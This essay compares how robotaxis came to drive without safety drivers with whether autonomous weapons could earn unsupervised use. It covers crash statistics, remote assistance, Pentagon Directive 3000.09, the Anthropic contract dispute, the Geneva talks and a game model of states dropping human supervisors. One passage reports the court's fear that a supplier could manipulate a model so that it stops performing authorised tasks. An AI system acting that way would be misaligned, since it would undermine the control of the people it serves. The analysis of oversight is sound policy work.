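So the software should now do more of what some staff had wrongly assumed it already did. An automatic check may well be an improvement, because a program can compare the dates of thousands of files without getting tired. But it can't find a note in a database it can't access, so it would help with a warning like the one from 2019 only if someone had also connected the systems. Staff who know about the check may review files less carefully. The command could test for that by comparing how many outdated files its reviewers catch with and without the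 check.

The military also cannot assume that more AI will make its strikes more accurate. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined the early use of AI in American targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. Reported harm rose after AI was introduced, though a change in the number or kind of strikes could also explain the increase.

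In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson also points out that the Pentagon has no rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after a strike does grave harm to civilians. Uber stopped testing its cars on public roads for nine months after one of them killed Elaine Herzberg. A country at war can't stop fighting for nine months, but it could stop striking any target whose file is as old as the one on Minab until someone has looked at a new photograph of it.

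## Can a weapon earn unsupervised use as robotaxis did?

Some people expect weapons to prove themselves under supervision and then operate without it, much as Waymo's robotaxis have. Waymo began testing cars with nobody in the driver's seat five months before a test car from its rival Uber killed Elaine Herzberg with a safety driver aboard. Waymo's cars have since driven hundreds of millions of miles without a human driver.

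### How Waymo emptied the driver's seat

Waymo removed the driver in steps. *Waymo rolls out autonomous vans without human drivers* (Krisher, 2017) reports that a minivan started driving itself around Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, on 19 October 2017, with one employee in the back seat. *Google's Waymo Is Launching a Driverless Ride-Hailing Service* (Korosec, 2017) put the number of minivans there without a test driver at about 100. Waymo (2023) reported its first million "rider-only" miles, driven without a human driver, more than five years after that first trip. By the end of June 2026, the total was 271.3 million.

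In 2017, Waymo could not have shown from its mileage that its cars killed fewer people than human drivers. By 2015, its test cars had driven only about 1.3 million miles by themselves. Today the company decides whether new software is safe enough with a safety case, a structured argument backed by tests and simulations. It later checks that decision against crash statistics.

This order is a problem for the safety driver argument, because Waymo gathered its best evidence after removing the drivers. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* argues that nothing can replace driverless experience, because a human supervisor may unconsciously smooth over situations that the software would have handled badly. The point is sound, though Waymo has an interest in making it. When a safety driver brakes early, engineers can only estimate what the car would have done. An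 army that followed Waymo's example would have to use a weapon unsupervised, partly to learn whether it needed a supervisor.

### What the crash record shows

Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, whoever was at fault. Human drivers would have had about 58 crashes causing serious injury or death, and Waymo's cars had about three, a reduction of 95 percent. They had 82 percent fewer crashes with any reported injury, though the reduction depends on the type of crash:

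| Crashes with any injury | Expected of human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |

Waymo does this analysis itself, but it uses crash reports that federal rules require and publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. Because many injuries in ordinary crashes are not reported to police, Waymo raises the figure for human drivers, assuming that 32 percent go unreported. This adjustment favours the company, but without it Waymo's cars would still have about 74 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

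Waymo's safety record excludes freeways and comes from cities that get little snow. Analysts also point out that the cars rely on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The figures are good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on the streets where Waymo chose to operate, but an army has much less choice about where it fights.

### Why 275 million miles

Road deaths are so rare that we can learn little about them even from this record. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a self-driving car would have to drive to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers, whose rate in the United States in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

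Suppose a car has a probability $p$ of causing a death on any given mile. The chance that it drives $n$ miles without one is $(1-p)^n$. For 95 percent confidence that the car is no worse than $p$, $n$ must be so large that a car exactly as bad as $p$ would get through without a death only 5 percent of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

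With $p = 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$, the answer is about 275 million miles. A single death would raise it to about 435 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles for a fleet with the same rate as human drivers.

Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone before releasing them. Waymo's fleet, which drove more than 4 million miles a week by February 2026, could cover that distance in about 16 months. But Waymo was able to build a fleet that size because it had already removed the drivers and was selling rides.

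Waymo's total mileage is just short of the threshold, and average human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance. Waymo says it does not report deaths separately because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. So although Waymo has the longest record of any robotaxi fleet in the United States, and a very strong one on injuries, it cannot yet pass RAND's test for deaths.

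### Tesla's quicker route

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with human supervisors in the front seats. Seven months later, it began offering rides without them in a few cars, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). Electrek's *Tesla starts Robotaxi rides without safety monitor in Austin* then reported video evidence that other Teslas with safety monitors inside were following these cars closely. By August, the Austin fleet appeared to be running fully autonomously, according to Bonk's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026).

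On 3 September, Tesla started carrying passengers in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry that day into how Tesla had certified that the car met safety standards, according to the agency's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

Tesla has published much less evidence than Waymo. In July its head of AI cited "zero notable incidents" in more than 380,000 unsupervised miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). By Waymo's estimate for Austin, average human drivers would have about 1.2 injury crashes over that distance and a 29 percent chance of having none. Tesla's claim would therefore be weak evidence even if "notable" covered every injury.

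In September, Dow (2026) reported Tesla's announcement that its robotaxis had reached the next milestone, 1 million unsupervised miles (*Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). In December, Tesla said its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not tell whether this included miles with a supervisor. Outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for the driverless cars without knowing this.

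Crash counts can also mislead in the other direction. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) covers eight crashes in the Cybercab's first two months. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, a Turkish report on the same crashes, says that four happened in driverless service at no more than about 8 km/h, and that the two that caused injuries happened during faster tests with a test driver aboard.

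### The people who help from a distance

Robotaxis without drivers still get human help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 remote agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If a car encounters something ambiguous, such as an obstructed lane, it can send a request for advice. An agent may suggest a path around the obstacle, and the car's software determines whether to follow it. The agents do not watch cars continuously, and Waymo does not expect them to prevent collisions. If the connection fails, the car should find a safe place to pull over.

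Other companies set different limits on what remote staff may do. Early in 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven developers about their remote staff. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, answered that Aurora's staff can advise its driverless trucks but cannot drive them. Tesla told Markey that its staff may take direct control as a last resort, if the car is stopped or nearly stopped, and drive it at up to 10 mph. In July, Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reported that Tesla had filed a crash report with regulators that was classed as a remote operator collision.

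*What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI* (Cummings, 2026) concludes from such arrangements that no company operates a true self-driving car. Cummings argues that all self-driving is "human-assisted driving", so any claim that AI drives better than people is false. The safety engineer Phil Koopman partly agrees. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he argues that an agent who tells a car the colour of a traffic light has done part of the driving, and that a Waymo car might count as Level 2 while getting help. Waymo replies that its software stays in control throughout, and that an outside audit classed the agents' work as assistance rather than remote driving.

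Cummings is right that the crash record reflects the work of both the cars and the remote staff, but the staff probably explain little of Waymo's advantage in avoiding collisions. Waymo's cars drive 4 million miles a week, so 70 agents provide about one hour of work for every 340 miles. Their advice also takes seconds to arrive, which is too slow to help when a child runs into the road.

A better answer would require knowing how often the staff step in. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, an investigation by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose this. It also describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote agent gave it incorrect information, although every company had said that its software would ignore dangerous advice.

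A safety driver watches the car continuously, while a remote agent responds only when the software sends a request for help. This spares the agent hours of boring observation, but it works only if the software can detect situations it can't handle and the vehicle can wait for a reply. A robotaxi can usually wait at the roadside, but a drone approaching a target may have only seconds, and jamming may block its request.

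### Failures that designers did not expect

Cummings used federal crash reports to sort the crashes of self-driving cars in California in 2023 into four groups:

| Cause | Share of crashes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Possible false detection | 50% | The car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, and the driver behind hits it |
| Unexpected action by someone else | 33% | The car responds badly when a truck backs up |
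| Missed detection | 10% | The car runs into a pole or a gate |
| Planning mistake | 7% | The car sees a cyclist but drives in a way that makes the cyclist hit it |

She writes that designers had anticipated only the last two groups, which together made up 17 percent of the crashes. The other groups surprised them on real roads, and this is her best evidence for using physical test ranges.

The 50 percent figure is less alarming than it looks. Cummings compares it with human drivers, who are hit from behind in only about 30 percent of their crashes. But a car that avoids most other kinds of crashes will be hit from behind in a larger share of its crashes, even if it is hit from behind less often. Rear-end collisions make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, yet there are 48 percent fewer of them than human drivers would have had. The word "possible" also matters, because a car may brake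 suddenly for something real that the driver behind did not see.

False detections would be much more dangerous in a weapon than in a car. A drone attacks whatever it mistakes for a tank, whereas a car that wrongly detects a pedestrian brakes, which is usually harmless.

Cummings's main example of an unexpected event took place in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian at night and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked hard but struck her, and she ended up underneath it. The car then drove to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. She spent almost a year in hospital.

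According to Cummings, the car had predicted a collision at least seven seconds beforehand, yet it sped up as it approached the spot. Its sensors registered the impact, but the software stopped tracking the woman once she was under the car. Pulling over is normally a safe fallback, but here it made her injuries worse because the software's model of the situation was wrong. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars that month, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year.

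### Cummings's claims about generative AI

Some of Cummings's case against generative AI in weapons is out of date. She writes that it cannot reliably solve mathematical problems and cites research from 2024. By late 2026, AI models had proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. Her figure of 53 percent accuracy in spatial reasoning comes from a study of programs that make pictures from text, so it is weak evidence of how well a current model interprets camera images.

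Her broader concern about spatial reasoning has better support. Waymo reported in 2026 that vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, reason well about complicated scenes but are too slow to control a car in real time and don't have enough spatial awareness on their own. Waymo uses them for hints, such as what a police officer's hand signals mean, and uses faster software for the immediate driving. A separate program checks each planned path against traffic laws and physical limits, which partly answers Cummings's complaint that generative AI cannot check its own work.

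Success in mathematics also doesn't show that a model would be reliable in a weapon. A researcher can run a model many times, check each proof and discard the bad ones, but an army can't undo a bad attack. Cummings's conclusion may therefore still be right for weapons, but it needs evidence from current models on tasks like recognising a vehicle through smoke.

### Why weapons do not collect comparable experience

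RAND's formula also works for weapons if it counts attacks instead of miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that a weapon makes a wrongful attack less than once in 1,000 times, an army would need about 3,000 attacks in a row without a wrongful one. To show a rate below one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000.

Few weapons have a record like that of robotaxis. By Hawley's count, Patriot had 11 engagements in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, two of them against friendly aircraft. Even if those 11 were a random sample, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 52 percent.

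Drones in Ukraine attack far more often, so a shortage of attacks may not be the main obstacle for much longer. But it will remain hard to find out which attacks were wrong. A car records its crash and the injured person can call the police, whereas an army usually cannot visit the site of its drone strike behind enemy lines. If the army learns of only one wrongful attack in five, a drone that seems to make one error in 1,000 attacks really makes one in 200.

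The attacks are also not independent tests, because they share software flaws, weather and decoys. If their errors have a correlation of just 0.01, 1,000 attacks provide about as much information as 91 independent ones.

A weapon's record can also become outdated. Waymo combines miles from many versions of its software, which is reasonable because a street in Phoenix changes little from one month to the next. But an enemy who discovers that a drone ignores vehicles covered in branches can cover its vehicles that way, making last month's results nearly useless.

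Air defence is a partial exception. A battery could run its software on live radar data in peacetime, with the launchers disconnected, and record every airliner it would have fired at. Ten radars that each track 1,000 aircraft a day would need about 300 days without an error to show that the software mistakes fewer than one aircraft in a million for a missile. This test would be useful and put nobody at risk. But airliners on scheduled routes with working transponders are easier to identify than aircraft like the Tornado that Patriot shot down in 2003.

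### Comparing cars and weapons

| | Robotaxi | Weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Other road users mostly want to avoid a crash | The enemy keeps looking for ways to make it fail |
| Fallback state | Usually a stop at the roadside | Holding fire, which may itself cost lives |
| Failure reports | Companies must report crashes to a regulator | Armed forces largely decide what to publish |
| Measure of success | Crashes and injuries per mile | No agreed measure |
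| Who bears the risk | Passengers and local road users | Often foreign civilians, as well as the army's own troops |
| Harm | An accident | Often the purpose |

People sometimes try to defeat robotaxis. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco disabled some by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The cars stopped, which was a nuisance but safe. Stopping would not be safe for a missile defence system, because an enemy who could disable it as easily would then fire missiles.

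Road crash reports have gaps too. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes federal records so heavily redacted that it is unclear what the public can learn from them. Even so, outsiders can check much of Waymo's record. Cummings notes that armed forces do not disclose problems with their AI's performance, which leaves policymakers unsure where to set limits.

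Almost everyone agrees that self-driving cars are better if they cause fewer injuries per mile. There is no similar measure for weapons, because people disagree about how many missed targets are as bad as one wrongful attack, and sometimes about whether someone who was killed was a fighter. Researchers have to judge whether each death from a weapon was a failure, whereas they can count every road death as one.

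Who bears the risk affects how quickly mistakes lead to changes. Californians who were worried about Cruise had a state government that could take its cars off the road. Villagers under the flight path of a foreign drone have no government that can ground it, and the army that sent it may consider their deaths acceptable.

A weapon's owner always has a reason to accept more risk, because a more cautious weapon attacks fewer real targets. Harm is never the aim of driving, so making a robotaxi more cautious does little more than delay some passengers.

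These differences are smallest for a gun that shoots down missiles at sea. Its owners bear much of the risk, testers can fire it at target drones, and both sides of a dispute would usually agree on whether a shot was correct. It could come closest to earning unsupervised use the way robotaxis did, although it has no safe way to stop during an attack. A drone that hunts people in a city differs from a robotaxi in every row of the table.

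### The fighter jet with safety pilots

The US Air Force has tested AI with something very close to a safety driver. The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 modified so that software can fly it. AI first flew the jet in December 2022, and in September 2023 it flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots aboard could switch off the AI, but DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, said they never had to during the dogfights. Frank Kendall, whom Hill and Gerras quote on the danger of keeping a human in the loop, rode in the jet in May 2024 with a safety pilot in the other seat.

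The safety pilots had some advantages over Vasquez in Tempe. Their flights were short and demanding, so boredom was unlikely, and they were experts at the task they were supervising. But they may have had less time to react. DARPA said the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph. If that was their closing speed, the jets were little more than a second from a collision.

The tests were too few to show that the AI could fly safely alone. DARPA's team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to the flight-critical software over 21 test flights. By RAND's method, even 21 perfect flights with unchanged software would rule out only an error rate above about 13 percent, or one flight in seven or eight.

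The dogfights also tested flying rather than the choice of targets. Neither jet fired real weapons, and the opponent was already identified, so the AI did not have to decide whether an unknown aircraft was an enemy fighter or an airliner, a decision the crew of the *Vincennes* got wrong.

The Air Force chose to modify more F-16s for AI tests with pilots aboard, but it has since moved towards uncrewed jets, which have no room for a safety pilot and are meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. The first of these, General Atomics' YFQ-42A, flew in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A followed in October. A person supervises them from the ground or from another aircraft, and the Air Force says that people will still decide when the jets use weapons. A long record of safe flights could justify leaving the pilot out of the cockpit, but it would be almost no evidence that the jet could be trusted to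 choose whom to attack.

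## Do laws, policies and rivalry between states keep the human in place?

The Air Force says people will decide when its uncrewed jets fire, but that is a policy, and the Pentagon can change its policies. The main American policy on the subject, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not require a human in the loop.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

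The directive's best-known sentence requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary does not define "appropriate", though it defines terms such as "failure" and "fielding". The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, and much of it explains how to get permission for weapons that attack without further input from an operator.

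The phrase does not specify what a person has to judge or when. An officer exercises human judgment by approving every missile launch, but also by picking a search area for a drone and having no further contact with it. One argument for this flexibility is that a rule strict enough for strikes on buildings could leave a ship defenceless against a salvo. But an inspector would struggle to prove that anyone had broken such a vague rule. Human Rights Watch criticised the 2023 edition for not clearing up an ambiguity left over from 2012. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the phrase was central to the American position in UN talks, so any change to it would have been very significant.

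The directive is much more exact about procedure. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. By then, testers must have assessed it in realistic conditions, including against an enemy trying to defeat it. Operators need clear steps for switching its functions on and off, and engineers must have shown they can reprogram it quickly if it goes wrong. If they later make substantial changes to its algorithms or targets, it may need a new review. These rules put most of the human control before launch, as Cummings proposes, although the officials who approve the weapon work for the department that wants it.

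Having a live supervisor can help exempt a weapon from the senior review. The exemption covers weapons that defend a crewed ship or a staffed base against a sudden or massed attack, provided that an operator supervises the weapon and it targets only objects. The Phalanx fits that description. This gives developers a reason to keep a supervisor, but the exemption applies to the attacks that leave a supervisor the least time to act.

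The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. LawAI, a legal research institute, lists a policy on autonomous weapons waivers among the notable provisions of the 2026 defence act. ETO AGORA, a database of AI legislation, summarises one such measure, which requires the Pentagon to tell congressional committees about any waiver within 30 days and explain why it was necessary.

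Outsiders cannot tell how strict the review is. In 2019, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed to go through it. The Pentagon later told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. The review may have discouraged risky proposals, or the exemptions may have covered everything the armed forces wanted to build.

### The January memo and the order to rewrite the directive

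The public text of the Pentagon's January 2026 memo on AI does not remove the requirement for human judgment, though Human Rights Watch wrote early that year that the memo had "apparently removed" it. The memo, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January, sets out an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Pentagon's new name. It mentions neither Directive 3000.09 nor human judgment over the use of force. Hegseth may have changed the rule in a separate, classified annex. But in June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive, and Arms Control Today was still describing the requirement as established policy that summer.

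Human Rights Watch has stronger evidence for its claim that the memo's priorities conflict with the directive's standards. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He listed testing and certification among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers", and set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The directive is departmental policy, so the board could probably waive parts of it. Hegseth also told officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo.

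He wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release. A six-week test like the one in the earlier drone example would not be finished by then. The deadline applies to general AI models rather than missile guidance software, but staff may use the general models to plan attacks.

Trump's June order, known as NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the directive every year, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The deadline was 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 version was probably still in force in early December 2026.

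In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned of the risks of a rapid update and asked how the Pentagon would limit them if it shortened testing or reduced human judgment. The January memo makes his worry reasonable. But according to CSIS, the stated purpose of the update is to keep pace with what AI can do, and a new edition could also tighten the rules by covering targeting software.

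Congress could protect the requirement by putting it in a statute, which Hegseth's board could not waive. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft 2027 defence act that would do this. Arms Control Today reports that the draft would also require weapons to allow human supervision, record how they selected targets, and let people intervene in an attack or end it. The Pentagon would have to collect data on failures and near misses.

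These provisions come closer to requiring a human on the loop than anything in the directive. They could be hard to apply to a drone that loses its link, unless a timer or an automatic shutdown counts as a way to end the attack. They would also rely on a testing office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two thirds. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon, and in the summer it was unclear whether the Senate's text would become law.

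### The dispute over Anthropic's contract

A supplier can also try to set limits through its contract. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using its AI model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". The weapons limit was stricter than the directive, which does not ban any type of autonomous weapon.

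In his January memo, Hegseth gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" terms into the department's AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later court opinion, Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and demanded that Anthropic accept such a term by 27 February. The company refused on 26 February, citing the concerns about reliability that Amodei had raised publicly.

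Lazarus (2026) reported in *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official* that Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, argued that no private company should be able to dictate the military's options. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out. The same day, Hegseth directed that the company be labelled a supply chain risk. According to Human Rights Watch, Hegseth quickly signed a deal with Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, which accepted "any lawful use".

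Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic went to court in San Francisco and Washington because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers.

The courts reached opposite results. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising the department's views on AI. On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on supply chain security. In the majority's view, the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the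 Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems. Anthropic said it was considering further review, and no later ruling is known.

The appeals court had to decide only whether the government could exclude a supplier, not whether a person should supervise a weapon. The Pentagon's position has some force, because a company that could alter a model during a war would have power over military operations that voters never gave it. But a contract for "any lawful use" restricts the Pentagon only as much as the law does, and neither the law nor the directive requires a human in the loop.

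The dispute also shows that one supplier's refusal can achieve little when a competitor will accept the terms. Trump added to the pressure on suppliers with NSPM-11. According to Crowell & Moring's summary, the memorandum requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the administration's AI policy.

### A command for autonomous warfare

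On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer that would bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the timetable in a one-page memo of 30 November. The planners are due to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December and send Trump their choice of commander by 7 January 2027. They want the command to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. The services will create their own component commands, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

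A new combatant command needs approval from Congress. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if Congress does not pass legislation. Much of the work could then begin before Congress has attached any conditions.

Vincent's report does not mention any rule on human oversight. The approved mission is to build and sustain affordable uncrewed systems quickly while "winning the cost exchange", which means spending less on weapons than the enemy loses or spends to stop them. A one-page timetable is an unlikely place for oversight rules, though, and the command would have some from the start because the current directive covers all combatant commands. It requires their commanders to use autonomous weapons in line with the weapons' testing, certification and approval.

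But the directive sets no limit on how many drones one person may supervise. The new command will have to decide that number if it deploys drones in large numbers, and its instructions to cut costs will give it a reason to choose a high one.

### What states agreed in Geneva

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

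At a conference in Geneva in November 2026, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

The United States preferred voluntary norms, according to Jurist. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons. It also raised procedural objections, and had blocked the agenda on the first day. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how supporters of a treaty gave up more and more of the text to win the two countries over:

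| Time | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
| About 2:00 on Saturday morning | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Final text | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions to agree to any negotiations. An "instrument" could be a treaty or a political declaration, and "by consensus" means that either Russia or the United States could veto it. A group of government experts will draft the text in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be binding.

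The Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference defended the outcome as a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules. Løvold concludes that states serious about such rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. States that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines did this in 1997, when they completed a separate treaty. But the United States, Russia and China never joined it, and the countries with the most advanced autonomous weapons might also stay out of a separate treaty on those weapons.

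Even a binding treaty might not keep a supervisor in place. The expert group's 2025 draft would accept a self-destruct mechanism instead of a person who can switch the weapon off.

### Two understandings between the United States and China

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's written account of their meeting. The commitment does not mention conventional weapons, or the warning systems that inform a nuclear decision, such as the one Petrov doubted in 1983. A leader could still make the final decision based on a false alarm from an AI system.

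Two years later, after talks between Trump and Xi, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). This much wider understanding could cover drones and targeting software as well as nuclear weapons. But it did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

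"Involved" could also mean very little, since it might describe either an officer who checks each target for an hour or one who launches a drone and then stops watching it. Neither understanding provides for inspections, but the 2024 one at least left a sentence that diplomats can quote when they think a government has broken it.

### The fear that the other side will go first

Rivalry may lead states to drop supervision even if they would rather keep it. In the January memo, Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". Supervisors take time and cost money, so a state that removes them may gain an advantage. A rival that fears this may remove its own supervisors first.

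A simple game shows when this happens. Two states each choose whether to keep their supervisors. The table gives one state's payoff in invented points, where $c$ is the harm that the state's unsupervised weapons do to it, for example by shooting down its own aircraft.

| | Rival keeps supervisors | Rival drops supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Keep supervisors | 3 | 0 |
| Drop supervisors | $4-c$ | $2-c$ |

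If $c$ is below 1, each state does better by dropping its supervisors, whatever its rival does. Both therefore drop them, and each ends up with less than the 3 points it could have had if both had kept them. A promise to keep them would not be enough, because each state would gain by breaking it. If $c$ is above 2, each state does better by keeping its supervisors, whatever its rival does, so no treaty is necessary.

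Between 1 and 2, each state does best by copying the other, so its choice depends on what it expects. If it thinks the rival will drop supervisors with probability $q$, it should keep its own when

$$3(1-q) > (4-c)(1-q) + (2-c)\,q, \quad\text{or}\quad q < c-1.$$

With $c$ at 1.5, a state keeps its supervisors unless it thinks its rival will probably drop theirs. If better software lowers $c$ to 1.2, the state drops its supervisors when it sees just over a 20 percent chance that the rival will do the same. More reliable weapons may therefore make restraint more fragile, and statements between rivals are most useful if they make this suspicion less likely.

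One reply to the competition argument is that unreliable weapons harm their users, or in other words that $c$ is high. The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003 support this, because they led the US Air Force to insist on approving every shot.

But $c$ includes only what a state's own side suffers, so self-interest protects its soldiers and pilots better than it protects foreign civilians. If a state's drone kills civilians deep in enemy territory, $c$ rises only to the extent that the state cares about them or loses something as a result, such as an ally's support.

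Outside missile defence and heavy jamming, the advantage of dropping supervision may also be smaller than in the competition argument. If a strike on a building can wait until tomorrow, the 4 in the table might fall to 3 or less, and a state would have no reason to remove its supervisors first.

Another reply is that states have kept some limits despite their rivalry. In 1995 the members of the same UN convention banned laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, and both the United States and Russia later accepted the ban. Even while fighting for its survival, Ukraine does not officially field weapons that select and attack targets without a person, although its forces have tested them.

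States find it easier to keep a limit when it takes away little military advantage. Armies had other ways to stop enemy soldiers, so they lost little by giving up blinding lasers. When a limit becomes a serious disadvantage, states may abandon it. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined.

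A limit on autonomy would also be harder to check than a ban on mines. A mine in the ground is evidence of a violation, but a software update could let a drone that needed approval for each attack start attacking by itself. Wreckage can help, as in Zaporizhzhia, where the missing antennas suggested that no pilot was in control, but an army could defeat that test by fitting an antenna and not using it.

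### Nobody can suspend an army's fleet

Car companies also compete, but a regulator can limit what they do to win. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars without needing the company's consent. A regulator can also hold every company to the same rule, so a developer that keeps its safety drivers has less reason to fear that a reckless competitor will get ahead by removing them. In the game above, the threat of suspension raises $c$ for any company that moves too early.

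No authority has this power over states at war. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions or an arms embargo, but the United States, Russia and China can each veto them. International courts may judge a commander years later, if a government hands the commander over.

A government can stop using its own weapons. In the United States, senior Pentagon officials can refuse to approve them, and Congress can withhold funding or write stricter rules. But these officials and legislators answer to a country that wants to win its wars, not to the people in the places where its drones fly.
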